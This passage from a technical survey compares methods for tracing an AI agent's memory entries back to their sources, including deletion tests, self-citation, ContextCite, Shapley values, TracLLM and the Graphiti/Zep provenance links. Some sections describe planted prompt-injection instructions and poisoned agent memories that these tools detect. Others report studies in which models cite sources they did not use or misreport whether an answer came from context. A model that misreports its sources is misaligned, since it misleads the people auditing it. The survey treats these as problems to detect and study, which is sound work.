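Someone then has to judge equivalence separately for each claim. If a rerun mentions the review but leaves out the notice, a single verdict on the whole entry would be "different", and BLIP would keep sentences that aren't needed to reproduce the mention of the review. Separate verdicts avoid this, but each one can be wrong. At 94% accuracy, and if mistakes are independent, the chance of judging ten claims correctly is only about 54% per rerun. The search is also likely to delete different sentences for each claim, so an entry with ten claims could take around ten times as much computation as an entry with one.

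The result also depends on the prompt. A model asked to summarize only c will write about the security review because it has nothing else to write about. This shows that c is sufficient for the claim, but not why the model recorded it when it had a hundred other messages to summarize. Turning each claim into a question would be closer to what Lin and colleagues tested, but it would no longer test how the agent writes its memory. A yes-or-no question is a particularly weak test, since the model may say yes without any source.

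Finally, the experiment has to be repeatable. When Lin and colleagues ran the same question 50 times with settings meant to remove randomness, the most common answer accounted for 97% to 99.8% of runs on average, counting paraphrases as equal. Long entries leave more room for variation. Nobody can run the experiment if the user has deleted the chat or the provider has retired the model.

### Citations by the model that writes the entry

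This is a reason to record sources when the model writes the entry. Wang and colleagues recommend that the record also distinguish raw observations, extracted facts, inferences and revised entries. The memory system in Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, splits memory into claims as it writes and requires each claim to link to at least one verbatim passage. But a claim about the release would meet this requirement even if it linked only to the lunch message.

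The model can name the sources in the same step as it writes the text, or in a second pass over the finished draft. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (2025) compares the two approaches. The test of self-named sources in the BLIP paper was of the second kind. For the first kind, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GenProve*, trained a model to follow each sentence with a list of source sentences and one of three labels for each:

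- quotation, if the new sentence copies the source's wording in whole or in part, with at most small grammatical changes;
- compression, if it faithfully shortens a long passage or several sentences;
- inference, if it states a conclusion that follows from one or more sources.

In the running example, c would get the label "quotation", and a and b would each get "inference". A reader could only guess from these labels that c is enough alone and that a and b are needed together, because two independent sources could also both get "inference". The list is flat lineage with a note on how the wording relates to each source.

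Wei and colleagues had GPT-4o draft the labels for a collection of long answers, and human annotators checked and corrected them. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on part of the collection, then used reinforcement learning to reward wording and citations that matched the reference answers. They scored citations by F1, which combines the share of a model's citations that are correct with the share of the correct citations that it found. A citation counted as correct only if both the sentence and the label were right. The resulting model, GenProve, scored 51 out of 100, ahead of GLM-4.5 with 45, Gemini 2.5 Pro with 43 and GPT-5 with 18. The other models had not trained on this collection's labels, so some of the gap may come from differences in how the models applied labels such as compression. When the researchers dropped the reward for wording, GenProve's F1 rose to 60, but its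 answers got worse.

The differences between the labels matter more for memory, because an agent's memory consists largely of compressed and inferred statements, for which self-citation scored lowest. A language model acting as judge scored GenProve's citations 4.43 out of 5 for quotation, 2.45 for compression and 1.40 for inference. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 4.33, 1.09 and 0.19. The judge also marked down answers in which an expected label was missing, so low scores do not always mean that the model cited the wrong sentence.

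An older experiment suggests a way to make attribution easier. In *Where did you get that?*, B, Conroy and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of summary. GPT-3.5 wrote one kind from full documents. For the other, a separate program picked out key sentences and GPT-3.5 paraphrased them. Analysts more often found full support for the paraphrased extracts. The comparison somewhat favored the extracts, because on one of the collections the analysts saw three candidate sentences from an extract of about five. Still, an agent that had to copy out the ticket and the policy before writing its entry would at least leave a short list of the material available to it.

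### Testing whether the citation is honest

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) distinguishes between support and influence in citations, calling support correctness and influence faithfulness. A model might write that Berlin is the capital of Germany because it learned this in training, then cite whichever document mentions Berlin. GenProve's training rewards agreement with annotators, who can judge whether a source supports a sentence but cannot see what the model used to write it.

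Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how easily a citation can be shifted to a different passage. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered questions from five passages and cited one passage after each sentence. The researchers then copied four words from one of its sentences to the end of a passage it had not cited for that sentence, left the original source in place, and ran the question again. The model cited the altered passage for that sentence in 9% to 15% of cases on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and in 3% of cases on a set based on web pages. Three search agents that other groups had trained from the same model, with rewards for correct answers, did about equally badly. By analogy, adding the words "release needs a security" to the lunch message might be enough to make a model cite that message as the source of the memory entry.

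In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) swapped internal signals in Llama-3.1-8B between runs with a relevant document and runs with an irrelevant one. Citing depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in both the document and the question. The model's internal state at the answer was not among the strongest factors, which suggests that citing and answering are partly separate processes. The study tested one small model on questions about single facts, so the results may not hold for larger models.

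Deletion tests like BLIP's can also improve a model's own citations. *SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) scores each citation by comparing two probabilities the model assigns to its own statement, one with only the cited sentences in the context and one with everything except those sentences. The method works on one statement at a time and measures the probability of its exact wording, so it needs no judge of equivalence, but it does need access to the model's probabilities. Choosing the best of up to ten candidate citations for each statement raised one model's average citation F1 from 73.8 to 77.5, and further training raised it to 79.1. These gains are in correctness, because GPT-4o scored the benchmark by judging whether the cited text supported the statement.

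When sources are alternatives, the score also rewards citing all of them together. In the running example, citing only c gives a low score because the model can still write the entry from a and b, and citing only a and b gives a low score because c remains. Citing all three gives a high score because only the lunch message is left. A model trained to maximise the score would thus learn to report the flat set {a, b, c}, which would again lose the fact that c is enough on its own.

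## ContextCite and Shapley values: measuring how much each source influenced the text

Researchers measure how much each source influenced an answer by removing sources in various combinations, running the model again and turning the results into one number per source. BLIP finds sources that are enough to reproduce an answer, but it does not measure their influence.

The calculations need a value v(S) for every set of sources S. In the running example, let v(S) be 1 if the model, given only the sources in S, still writes that the 12 June release needs a security review, and 0 otherwise. If the model reasons correctly, v(S) is 1 whenever S contains c or contains both a and b. In experiments, v(S) is more often the probability that the model assigns to its original text when given only the sources in S.

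### Leave-one-out and Shapley values

The simplest score, leave-one-out, is the drop in v when a single source is removed. In the running example it is zero for every source, because the remaining sources are always enough to produce the claim. The chat message, which can produce the claim on its own, therefore gets the same score as the message about lunch.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's gains among its members, avoids this by also considering smaller sets. Suppose someone adds the sources to an empty context one at a time, in random order, and credits each source with the change in v when it arrives. A source's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

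φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of sources, and the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain source i. The fraction is the probability that exactly the sources in S arrive before i.

In the running example, d never changes v, so only the six orders of a, b and c matter. The policy (b) completes the claim in the order a, b, c, and the ticket (a) completes it in the order b, a, c. In the other four orders, c arrives before a and b are both present, so c gets the credit. The Shapley values are therefore 1/6 for a, 1/6 for b, 2/3 for c and 0 for d. They add up to 1 because Shapley values always sum to the difference between v for all the sources and v for none.

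Calculating Shapley values exactly takes a run for every subset of the sources, so researchers usually average over a sample of random orders, each of which takes about n runs for n sources.

### ContextCite

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) estimates influence with less computation. It splits the context into sentences and makes 32 random selections, keeping each sentence with probability one half. For each selection, it computes the probability p that the model would produce its original statement. The model doesn't write anything new, so nobody has to judge whether two texts mean the same thing.

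The program then fits a linear model that predicts log(p/(1 − p)) based on which sentences were present. It predicts this quantity instead of p because a sum of weights can fall outside p's range of 0 to 1. The fitting method, LASSO, sets most weights to exactly zero. Each remaining weight is the score for its sentence.

With LASSO, 32 runs are enough even for a context of 98 sentences, if only a few of those sentences matter. The number of runs needed then grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues supported the assumption that few sentences matter by removing sentences one at a time and counting those whose removal changed the probability by at least a factor of two. This check can miss sources that duplicate one another, as in the running example, where the count would be zero.

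A linear model also fits the running example badly. Fitting one to v for all 16 sets, without LASSO, gives weights of 1/4 for a, 1/4 for b, 3/4 for c and 0 for d. It predicts 1/4 for the ticket alone, where the true value is 0, and 1/2 for the ticket and the policy together, where the true value is 1. A sum of separate weights can't represent an effect that occurs only when a and b are both present.

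Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on up to 1,000 examples from each of three collections, using two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. They measured how far the probability of a statement fell when they removed the highest-scoring sentences, and how well the scores predicted the effect of random removals. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, similarity of meaning, and two measures of the model's internal activity. One of those two measures, attention (the weights with which a model draws on earlier words as it writes), came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini.

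The scores also helped find hidden instructions that an attacker had planted in the context. In three sets of successful attacks, ContextCite ranked the planted text first in 85%, 90% and 99% of cases. The first two sets contained only about 20 attacks each. In some of the failures, the attack had changed the answer only slightly.

ContextCite takes about 32 times as much computation as the original answer, though the runs can happen in parallel. The same runs can be used for every statement in the answer, so an entry with ten claims takes little more computation than an entry with one. With BLIP, the computation could rise about tenfold. ContextCite requires the model's probabilities for a given text, which many commercial providers do not supply.

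Scoring one statement at a time can miss a source's influence when a statement follows from an earlier one. In an example from the paper, a model writes that a man was born in 1990 and then that he is 34. The source for his birth year may get no credit for his age, because the year is already in the model's answer. The same could happen in a memory entry that reads "The 12 June release includes the payments module and needs a security review". The ticket that mentions the payments module may get no credit for the words about the review, because the module is already in the entry by then.

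### Longer contexts and faster methods

An agent's context can hold far more text than these tests used. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) narrows the search for the K most influential passages by scoring groups of passages first. It divides the context into at most 2K groups, scores each one and keeps the K with the highest scores. It then splits each of those groups in half and repeats the process until every group is a single passage.

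In one test, the researchers inserted the same malicious instruction five times into documents that averaged about 11,000 words, then used each method to select five passages as the cause of the wrong answer. Precision is the share of those five that contained part of the instruction. Times are for one output of Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | Precision | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|
| Each passage on its own | 0.94 | 4 |
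| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192 |
| Shapley values, 5 random orders | 0.68 | 456 |
| Shapley values, 20 random orders | 0.95 | 1,876 |
| ContextCite, 500 random selections | 0.72 | 411 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 404 |

Leave-one-out failed for the same reason as in the running example, because removing any one copy of the instruction left four others. Each copy was enough to produce the output by itself, so giving the model one passage at a time worked as well as TracLLM, with about a hundredth of the computation.

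Testing each source alone fails when sources influence the text only in combination. In another test, one planted text gave Bob's favourite phrase, and the other told the model to answer with Bob's favourite phrase. Testing passages alone found 14% of the planted texts, while TracLLM found 95%. In the running example, testing sources alone would find the chat message but miss the ticket and the policy.

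TracLLM also changes the Shapley value. It averages only the largest 20% of a source's credits, on the grounds that most orders reveal little about a source that needs a partner. With many random orders, this would raise a and b from 1/6 to 5/6 and c from 2/3 to 1. The ticket and the policy become much harder to overlook, but the scores look almost like the flat set {a, b, c}. Wang, Zou and colleagues proved that their search finds every responsible text when the output needs all of them, or when any one of them is enough. The proof does not cover the running example, which mixes the two cases.

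The TracLLM paper also tests the method on a health records agent that used 50 past experiences from its memory as context, three of which an attacker had planted. The attacks succeeded in 74% to 93% of cases, depending on the type of attack. Removing the five memories that TracLLM identified reduced the success rate to between 0% and 7%.

*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) scores individual tokens, which helps when a user wants the source of one name or number. Without running the language model again, it takes each token of the answer, finds the places in the context where the preceding words are most similar to the answer's, and checks whether the same token comes next. Because this lookup is simple, the method can calculate the Shapley value of each context token exactly, in time that grows with the length of the context or, in some versions, with its square.

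TokenShapley's scores therefore measure how well the context predicts the answer through a lookup, which may differ from how the language model used the context. On questions about Wikipedia pages, TokenShapley found the labelled evidence about as well as ContextCite with 256 runs (F1 scores of 0.417 and 0.412). It did worse on news summaries written by Llama-3-8B, where removing its top-ranked sentences lowered the log-probability of the summary by 1.01, compared with 1.38 for ContextCite with 64 runs. The lookup also needs exact matches, so it misses paraphrases. If a memory entry says "sign-off" where the policy says "review", the policy gets no credit for that word.

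A newer method, *OmniTrace* (2026), uses attention from a single pass and also covers images, audio and video. It recovered 77% to 96% of the effect measured by leave-one-out, with much less computation. This makes it attractive for routine use, but agreement with leave-one-out is weak evidence that it measures the influence of duplicate sources correctly.

### Scores compared with provenance formulas

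Shapley values rank c first and the lunch message last, but unlike the provenance polynomial ab + c, they don't show that a and b work only together. Quite different formulas can produce identical scores, as the table shows.

| Formula | Shapley values of a, b, c | Leave-one-out scores of a, b, c | The claim after the removal of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab + c | 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 | 0, 0, 0 | stays |
| ac + bc | 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 | 0, 0, 1 | disappears |
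| a + b + c | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0, 0, 0 | stays |
| abc | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1, 1, 1 | disappears |

The formula ac + bc would arise if c were the company policy, and a and b were two tickets that each listed the payments module. The claim would then need the policy. In the running example, c is the chat message, and the claim survives without it. An administrator who sees a score of 2/3 cannot tell which situation applies. The last two rows differ just as much, since one describes three independent confirmations and the other describes a claim that fails if any one source fails.

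Leave-one-out scores distinguish the two formulas in each pair, so it makes sense to report both kinds of score. Even together, they don't always identify the formula. Both kinds of score are the same for ab + ac + bc, where any two of the three sources are enough, as for a + b + c, where any one is enough.

Scores for combinations of sources would preserve more of the structure than scores for single sources. Behnam (2026) explains in *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* that any v can be split in exactly one way into amounts that belong to particular sets of sources. In the running example, the amounts are +1 for {a, b}, +1 for {c} and −1 for {a, b, c}, which is negative because having both routes is worth no more than having one. Dividing each amount equally among the members of its set gives the Shapley values, but loses the information about which sources belong together.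 For example, a gets 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, and c gets 1 − 1/3 = 2/3.

Testing every combination is impractical, so programs have to search for the few that matter. *SPEX* (2025) does this by assuming that most joint effects are zero. In one text of 128 sentences, it ranked the three that people had marked as relevant as the most important group of three.

### Why scores do not carry over from one rewrite to the next

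Unlike provenance formulas, scores do not carry over to later entries. The second entry, "Book the security team by 5 June", needs both the first entry and e, the email asking for a week's notice, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2 for that step alone. Multiplying the first entry's 1/2 by the scores of its own sources gives a different result from calculating Shapley values directly from the original sources.

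| Source | Multiplying the scores of the two steps | Calculating from the original sources |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| b | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| c | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| e | 1/2 | 7/12 |

Multiplication treats the first entry as a single item that is equally likely to arrive before or after e. But the first entry can be completed by either of two routes, so when the original sources arrive in random order, it is complete before e in 7 of 12 cases. In those cases e completes the second claim and gets the credit.

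The gap widens with more rewrites. Let f be a message saying that the security team accepts bookings only through a form, and suppose a third entry needs both the second entry and f. Multiplying the scores gives 1/2 for f and 1/4 for e. But e and f are equally necessary, and calculating from the original sources gives each 23/60.

Suppose instead that an entry starts from one source, each of ten rewrites adds one more, and all 11 are necessary. Each source's true score is 1/11, but multiplication gives the oldest one 1/1,024. Any system that stores influence weights on the links between entries and drops the weak ones could therefore discard a source without which the entry would not exist.

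An investigator can avoid the error by removing original sources and rerunning the whole chain of rewrites, but each test then takes one model call per rewrite. For a database query, it is easier to substitute the formulas first and calculate the scores at the end.

### Credit across a whole memory store

Some researchers use the same calculations to measure how stored entries help or harm an agent's later work. Here v(S) is the agent's success on a task when it has only the memories in S. A high score means that an entry is useful, but it doesn't show which sources the entry was made from.

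Harmful entries often have duplicates, particularly when an agent has saved the same mistake in several wordings. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) proved in *MeClear* that if either of two such entries lowers success by Δ, and having both does no more damage, leave-one-out gives each a score of zero, while their Shapley values are −Δ/2 each. Their program first checks entries with leave-one-out, then estimates Shapley values from 16 random orders and hides the most harmful entries for the current question. It keeps them hidden only if the answer improves, and it does not change the store.

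In one case, the correct answer was December 2023, but two planted memories gave January 2023 in different words. MeClear found both memories, which leave-one-out had missed, and the agent then answered correctly. Their estimated scores were −0.094 and −0.219, although removing either memory from the full set had the same effect. Part of that difference may be chance, because the estimates used only 16 random orders.

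Yang and colleagues ran 745 such cases, each with five retrieved memories. MeClear restored the right answer in about 82% of them, compared with 57% for leave-one-out. In the 285 cases with two redundant bad memories, MeClear's rate was 68% and leave-one-out's was 6%. Across all cases, MeClear named exactly the right set 47% of the time, compared with 54% for ProxySPEX, a method that looks for joint effects.

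Redundancy also dilutes Shapley values. If r duplicate entries together do harm Δ, each scores −Δ/r. MeClear acts only on entries that score below −0.05, so if Δ is 1 and an agent has retrieved 20 copies of the same mistake, each copy scores exactly −0.05 and MeClear acts on none of them. This could not happen with the five memories in the tests, but it could in an agent that retrieves many entries at once.

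These experiments control which memories the agent sees. Ordinary logs are harder to use because most agents retrieve the same number of memories for every question. Behnam proved that no one can determine any memory's value from logs with this fixed number, however long they are.

Suppose an agent always retrieves two memories and succeeds 70% of the time, whichever two they are. It might succeed 50% of the time with no memories, with each memory adding 10 points, or 90% of the time with none, with each memory subtracting 10 points. Both explanations predict 70% for every pair, so testing more pairs can't distinguish between them. A log of such runs can still show that one memory is better than another, which may be enough to rank them, but it can't show whether either is worth keeping.

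Behnam checked 55 configurations of 14 standard memory benchmarks, and none made it possible to determine the value of even one memory. Most of the benchmarks also give each question or document its own memories, which leaves too few observations per memory. Varying the number of retrieved memories is necessary, but it is not enough if the agent always takes the top memories from the same ranking. When the agent retrieved the top three, five or eight memories from a shared store built from HotpotQA questions, only 0.1% of the values could be determined.

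LEDGER, Behnam's alternative, also varies how many memories the agent retrieves, but reserves part of each retrieval for relevant memories it has seldom used. This raised the share to 80% and lowered accuracy by 2.6 percentage points, but on a collection of long conversations accuracy rose by 2.7 points. The analysis behind these figures assumes that each memory contributes separately. Determining joint effects among three memories from the log as well, as in the running example, would require the agent to use at least four different retrieval sizes.

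In *Dual-Grained Agent Memory and Shapley Context Attribution for Multimodal Agentic Learner*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) run experiments in advance instead of relying on ordinary logs. They store general rules for solving problems, try different subsets of the rules (including none and all of them) on training problems, and add up each rule's Shapley values. The agent later ranks rules by this total and by similarity to the question. The calculation counts untried subsets as failures, which can distort the scores when there are many rules and few runs.

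### Content from the model's weights

All these methods divide credit among texts in the context, but a model can also write something it learned in training. Suppose that with none of the four sources, the model would still write the claim about the security review with probability 0.4, because it has learned that releases often need one. If either route raises the probability to 1, the Shapley values are 0.1 for a, 0.1 for b, 0.4 for c and 0 for d. They add up to 0.6, and the remaining 0.4 is not credited to any recorded source. If the model would always write the claim regardless of which sources it had, every source scores zero, even a message the model copied word for word.

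A low score can mean that a source is irrelevant or that the model had already learned its content. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) tested ContextCite, TracLLM, TokenShapley and a fast version of leave-one-out on models before and after training them on some of the material. For Llama 3 8B, the agreement between the passage rankings before and after training was only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical. None of the methods could reliably distinguish between learned and new passages.

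Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, compared a model's internal state with and without a document, and could often tell from the difference whether the document had been in the training data. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, their method scored 0.71 to 0.95 across nine models, while methods that used only the probability of the document's text scored 0.55 to 0.60. But a model may have seen a document in training and still read the answer from its context, so the test does not show where a particular sentence came from.

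Asking a model which source it used is no substitute for measuring each source's influence. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, had four models answer factual questions and then say whether each answer came from the document or from their own knowledge. Removing a model's stored internal record of the document before the second question never changed its report. Replacing the stored record of the question and answer with one from another run did change it, even though the words were the same. The report therefore depends on a state left over from answering, not on rechecking the document.

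Influence functions address a different question: which training examples affected the model's output. They estimate how an output would change if one training example had slightly more weight, without training the model again. For an output measure f, such as the log-probability of a memory entry, the estimated rate of change is

−∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where L(z) is the model's error on training example z, ∇ denotes the derivatives with respect to the model's weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training error. Roughly, the result is large when a small change in the weights that would reduce the error on z would also change the output a lot. Xiao and colleagues list influence functions among the methods for tracing outputs to training data. Another approach, datamodels, predicts the effect of leaving out training examples, and ContextCite borrows much of its design from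 it.

For a memory entry with no recorded source, an influence function could at best suggest which training documents shaped the model's general knowledge. The agent never received those documents as messages or files, and the calculation needs the training data and the weights, which most developers of agents do not have. It is more practical to run the model with an empty context and record the model's version and the probability that it writes the claim. If that probability is high, the model may write the claim again even after every source is deleted from the agent's memory.

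## Graphiti: a set of source links on every stored fact

BLIP and ContextCite run the model again to find out where a text came from. A memory store can avoid some of this work by saving links to the sources when it writes an entry. Graphiti, the open-source software underneath Zep's commercial agent memory, does this for every fact it stores.

### From source text to stored fact

Graphiti calls each source an episode. An episode can be a chat message, a piece of a document or a structured record, and Zep keeps its text unchanged. A language model then extracts entities, such as people or drugs, and facts that each relate one entity to another. The entities become nodes in a graph, and the facts become edges between them.

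In Zep's medical example, the penicillin allergy is an edge between the patient and the drug. The edge lists three source episodes (the health record, the laboratory report and the intake chat), and a doctor can follow these links to the original texts. Zep says that saving the links adds little overhead compared with the model calls that build the graph.

Zep's *Episode metadata projection* defines what goes into each list. A fact links to the episode the model first extracted it from and to any later episode that repeats or invalidates it. An entity links to every episode that mentions it, and the summary of a chat thread links to every message in the thread.

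On Graphiti's home page, Zep promises "full lineage from derived fact to source", but its definition can leave out texts that the model used. In a March 2026 copy of Graphiti's code on Glama, a directory of software for AI agents, the program gives the model recent episodes as background whenever it extracts facts from a new one. Suppose the ticket (a) arrives first and the policy (b) second. While reading the policy with the ticket as background, the model could conclude that the 12 June release needs a security review. Under Zep's definition, that fact is linked to b but not to a. When the chat message (c) repeats the fact, the list of links becomes {b, c}, still without the ticket.

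Graphiti can record all three sources if it reads them in one prompt, which Zep made possible in version 0.29.0. Graphiti numbers the episodes in the prompt and attaches the numbers of the source episodes to each fact it extracts. The model probably supplies these numbers, in which case they are self-citations and can be wrong in the usual ways. At best, the fact about the review gets links to a, b and c, but not to the lunch message.

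### Merges, repeats and contradictions

Source links have to be updated as the graph changes. When Graphiti classifies two nodes as the same entity, it merges them and keeps the links from both. For example, if it merges "the 12 June release" with "the payments launch", the merged node links to every episode that mentioned either name.

Like any flat lineage, the combined list does not record whether an entry needed both sets of sources. If the merge was a mistake and there were really two releases, the list also does not record which episode mentioned which release, so somebody has to reread the episodes to separate them.

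Each repeat of a fact makes its list of sources longer, even if the repeat is not an independent confirmation, and c may not be one. The agent can even confirm its own entry. If the team stores the agent's replies as episodes and the agent tells a developer that the release needs a review, Graphiti adds that reply to the list. The fact could then remain in memory after all of its original sources are gone.

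When a new episode contradicts a fact, Graphiti keeps the fact and gives it an end date. Daniel Chalef, Zep's founder, gave an example in a talk (Chalef, 2026, in *Citation Needed*). A customer loves Adidas shoes, but three months later the shoes fall apart and he returns them with an angry message. Graphiti gives the fact that he loves Adidas shoes an end date and adds the angry message to its list of episodes.

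Each fact has separate dates for when something changed in the world and when the system learned of it. Mintlify's *Temporal model*, a guide to Graphiti, explains that the old fact's end date is the new fact's start date. Suppose the team moved the payments module to July on 8 June, and the agent processed a message about it on 11 June. The stored fact "the 12 June release includes the payments module" would end on 8 June, and the system would separately store 11 June as the date it recorded the change. An auditor can then see that an agent relying on the old fact on 9 June was wrong but had no way of knowing it.

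Developers who load an archive in bulk may not get these dates. In the March 2026 code, the bulk import function did not extract dates or check for contradictions. A store built this way can contain both an old release plan and its replacement, with nothing to show that the old plan no longer applies.

### Any source or all sources

Developers can tag an episode when they store it, for example as verified or unverified, and then filter facts by the tags of their sources. In Zep's example, a fact has two verified sources and one unverified source. Zep lets developers choose whether their application treats the fact as verified, and the right choice depends on which mistake is worse. For an allergy, missing a real warning is worse, so one source is enough to block a prescription. For a patient's consent to an operation, acting without consent is worse, so every source has to be verified.

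Zep's search filters implement only the first rule, so a fact passes if at least one of its episodes meets the filter's conditions. Joining conditions with AND requires only a single episode to meet them all, though a developer might expect it to require every source to meet them. The written version of Chalef's talk points this out and says that an application has to check whether all sources are verified.

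An application can do this because Zep now returns the tags along with each fact, a change it announced in *Episode metadata on derived objects*. But the check is easy to get wrong because Zep combines the tags of all the sources and removes duplicates, so an episode without a tag leaves no trace. A fact with one verified source and one untagged source has the single value "true" for verified, just like a fact with two verified sources. The consent rule therefore works only if the team tags every episode, including the unverified ones, or checks each episode separately.

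Contradictions also complicate the filters. Suppose a patient mentions an allergy in a chat, and a verified test later rules it out. Graphiti adds the test result to the allergy fact's source list because the result invalidated the fact. A search for facts with a verified source can then return the allergy, even though the verified source contradicts it, so the application also has to check the fact's end date.

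Neither rule works for the running example. The any-source rule accepts the claim when only the policy is verified, although the policy doesn't cover which modules are in the 12 June release. The all-sources rule rejects the claim when the ticket and the policy are verified but the chat message is not, even though those two are enough to establish it.

### Deleting a source

According to Zep's *Deleting Data from the Graph*, deleting an episode also deletes a fact only if the fact's list contains no other episode. If a patient deletes the intake chat, the fact about the penicillin allergy stays because the health record and the laboratory report remain in its list. A note that the patient prefers contact by chat is deleted because it had no other source. The rule works well here if each of the three documents mentions the allergy.

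A set of source links works less well when sources support a fact only in combination. If the team deletes the ticket and the chat message, the policy is still in the list, so the agent still treats the 12 June release as needing a security review. The policy alone does not support that conclusion. It does not mention 12 June, so the surviving sentence also reveals information that came only from the deleted sources.

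In the notation for database queries, deleting a source sets its variable to zero. Zep's rule treats every list of sources as a sum, in this case a + b + c, although the correct formula is ab + c. An earlier version of Zep's documentation gave the opposite rule, under which deleting an episode deleted every fact associated with it, which amounts to the product abc.

Zep says Graphiti provides the current rule as a function called remove_episode. In the copy of the code on Glama, the function follows a different rule. It deletes a fact if the deleted episode is first in the fact's list, regardless of how many others remain, and keeps the fact otherwise. For a list that begins with the ticket, this is equivalent to the formula a.

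The table compares the three rules for every possible deletion, assuming that the fact has the list a, b, c in that order.

| Deleted sources | Correct result (ab + c) | Zep's current rule (a + b + c) | Graphiti's code, March 2026 (a) | Zep's earlier rule (abc) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | keep | keep | delete | delete |
| b | keep | keep | keep | delete |
| c | keep | keep | keep | delete |
| a and b | keep | keep | delete | delete |
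| a and c | delete | keep | delete | delete |
| b and c | delete | keep | keep | delete |
| a, b and c | delete | delete | delete | delete |

The current rule is wrong in two of the seven cases, and both times it keeps a claim that has lost its support. The March code is wrong in three cases, sometimes keeping unsupported claims and sometimes deleting supported ones. In the medical example, the March code's result depends on which document arrived first. If the patient filled in the intake chat before the hospital sent the records, deleting the chat would delete the allergy warning, even though the two clinical documents remain.

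Zep's notes for version 0.29.0 do not mention a change to remove_episode, though a later version may have corrected the function. Developers who depend on the published rule should read the function in the version they install and check how their software calls it. In *Erasing what was extracted*, the developer mdproctor found that a delete request to Graphiti's web server removed the episode but left all the facts from it in place.

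Even where the published rule works as described, it can leave information from a deleted episode in an entity's summary, which a language model updates as new facts arrive. When a user deletes an episode, Zep keeps any entity that other episodes mention and does not rewrite its name or summary. For example, if the summary of the 12 June release includes the colleague's remark that the review is needed because of a new login page, deleting the chat message leaves that sentence in the summary. Summaries are the part of Graphiti most like the memory entries that agents write in free text, but their links are among the least precise because an entity's list contains every episode that mentions it. A team that has to be certain of erasing a source could discard everything the model wrote with that source in its context, but it would also lose much unrelated material.

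Deleting a message also does not undo a contradiction it caused. Suppose a colleague announces by mistake that the payments module has moved to July, then deletes the message. Zep still marks the earlier fact, that the module is in the 12 June release, as no longer valid, even though its only remaining source is the ticket that supports it. If the team instead deletes the ticket but keeps the message about July, the old fact stays in the graph because the message that contradicted it is still listed as one of its sources, which is a problem for privacy.

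### Provenant Memory: links that record a relation

Part of the trouble is that one list contains both the episodes that support a fact and those that contradict it. Qin and Lu (2026), in *Memory of Memory*, describe a system called Provenant Memory that gives each link a type. It stores facts as values under keys, such as "12 June" under "release date of the payments module". There are four main types of link:

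- supported-by connects a value to an observation that supports it;
- supersedes connects a value to the older value it replaced;
- alternative-of connects a value to a competing value for the same key;
- revokes connects a record of a retraction to the value retracted.

When new information arrives, a language model chooses one of six operations. "Accept" makes the new value current and keeps the old one as superseded. "Reject" also makes the new value current, but marks the old one as always having been wrong. "Contest" provisionally keeps the current value and records the new one as an alternative, and "resolve" later chooses between them. "Revoke" withdraws the current value. "Noop" leaves the value unchanged and adds a supported-by link.

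The links allow the system to undo a mistake without using a model to reconstruct the earlier value. Suppose the release date of the payments module changes from 12 June to July, and a colleague then writes that the July announcement was an error, without repeating the original date. The "revoke" operation marks July as revoked, follows its "supersedes" link back to 12 June and makes that date current again. A second retraction would go back one more step. A plain archive of messages would still contain the original date, but someone would have to work out which older date July had replaced.

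Qin and Lu tested this kind of recovery on 140 cases about the locations of household objects. In each case, a false update replaced the correct location, and a later message retracted the update without restating the original location. Provenant Memory recovered the correct location every time, compared with 0% when it did not keep old values. The 0% was almost guaranteed, because the system had deleted the only copy of the answer. Plain search over the original messages, a more demanding comparison, recovered 98% of the locations when the retraction came straight after the false update, and 92% when 32 unrelated events came between them.

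Graphiti never recovered the correct location, although it was still in all its graphs. Graphiti had marked the original fact as invalid and had no operation to make it valid again. Similarly, deleting a contradicting episode in Zep does not restore a fact. All the systems used a small model, Qwen3-4B, which probably put Graphiti at a disadvantage. On a different test with simple questions about changing facts, using a larger model for extraction raised Graphiti's accuracy from 15% to 77%. But even with a larger model, Graphiti would have no operation to make an invalid fact valid again.

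Typed links also helped when two reports disagreed and neither was clearly newer or more reliable. Provenant Memory recorded both reports in all 140 cases, and after a later observation resolved the disagreement, it answered correctly in 98% of cases. Graphiti kept both reports valid in only 11% of cases and later answered correctly in 39%.

### Stale answers in ordinary conversation

The household tests used sentences built from templates, with an obvious key for each fact. Qin and Lu also used 78 questions from LongMemEval, a collection of long chat histories in which people mention a fact and later revise it. An answer is stale if it gives the old value.

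| Method | Correct answers | Stale answers |
|---|---|---|
| MemoryOS, which searches past sessions | 60.3% | 19.4% |
| Provenant Memory, search over single messages | 69.2% | 23.6% |
| The same search, with outdated messages removed | 65.4% | 10.9% |

The paper's headline result, a fall from 19.4% to 10.9%, compares two different systems. Within Provenant Memory, removing outdated messages lowered the rate from 23.6% to 10.9% but reduced accuracy somewhat, because the system also removed messages that were still needed.

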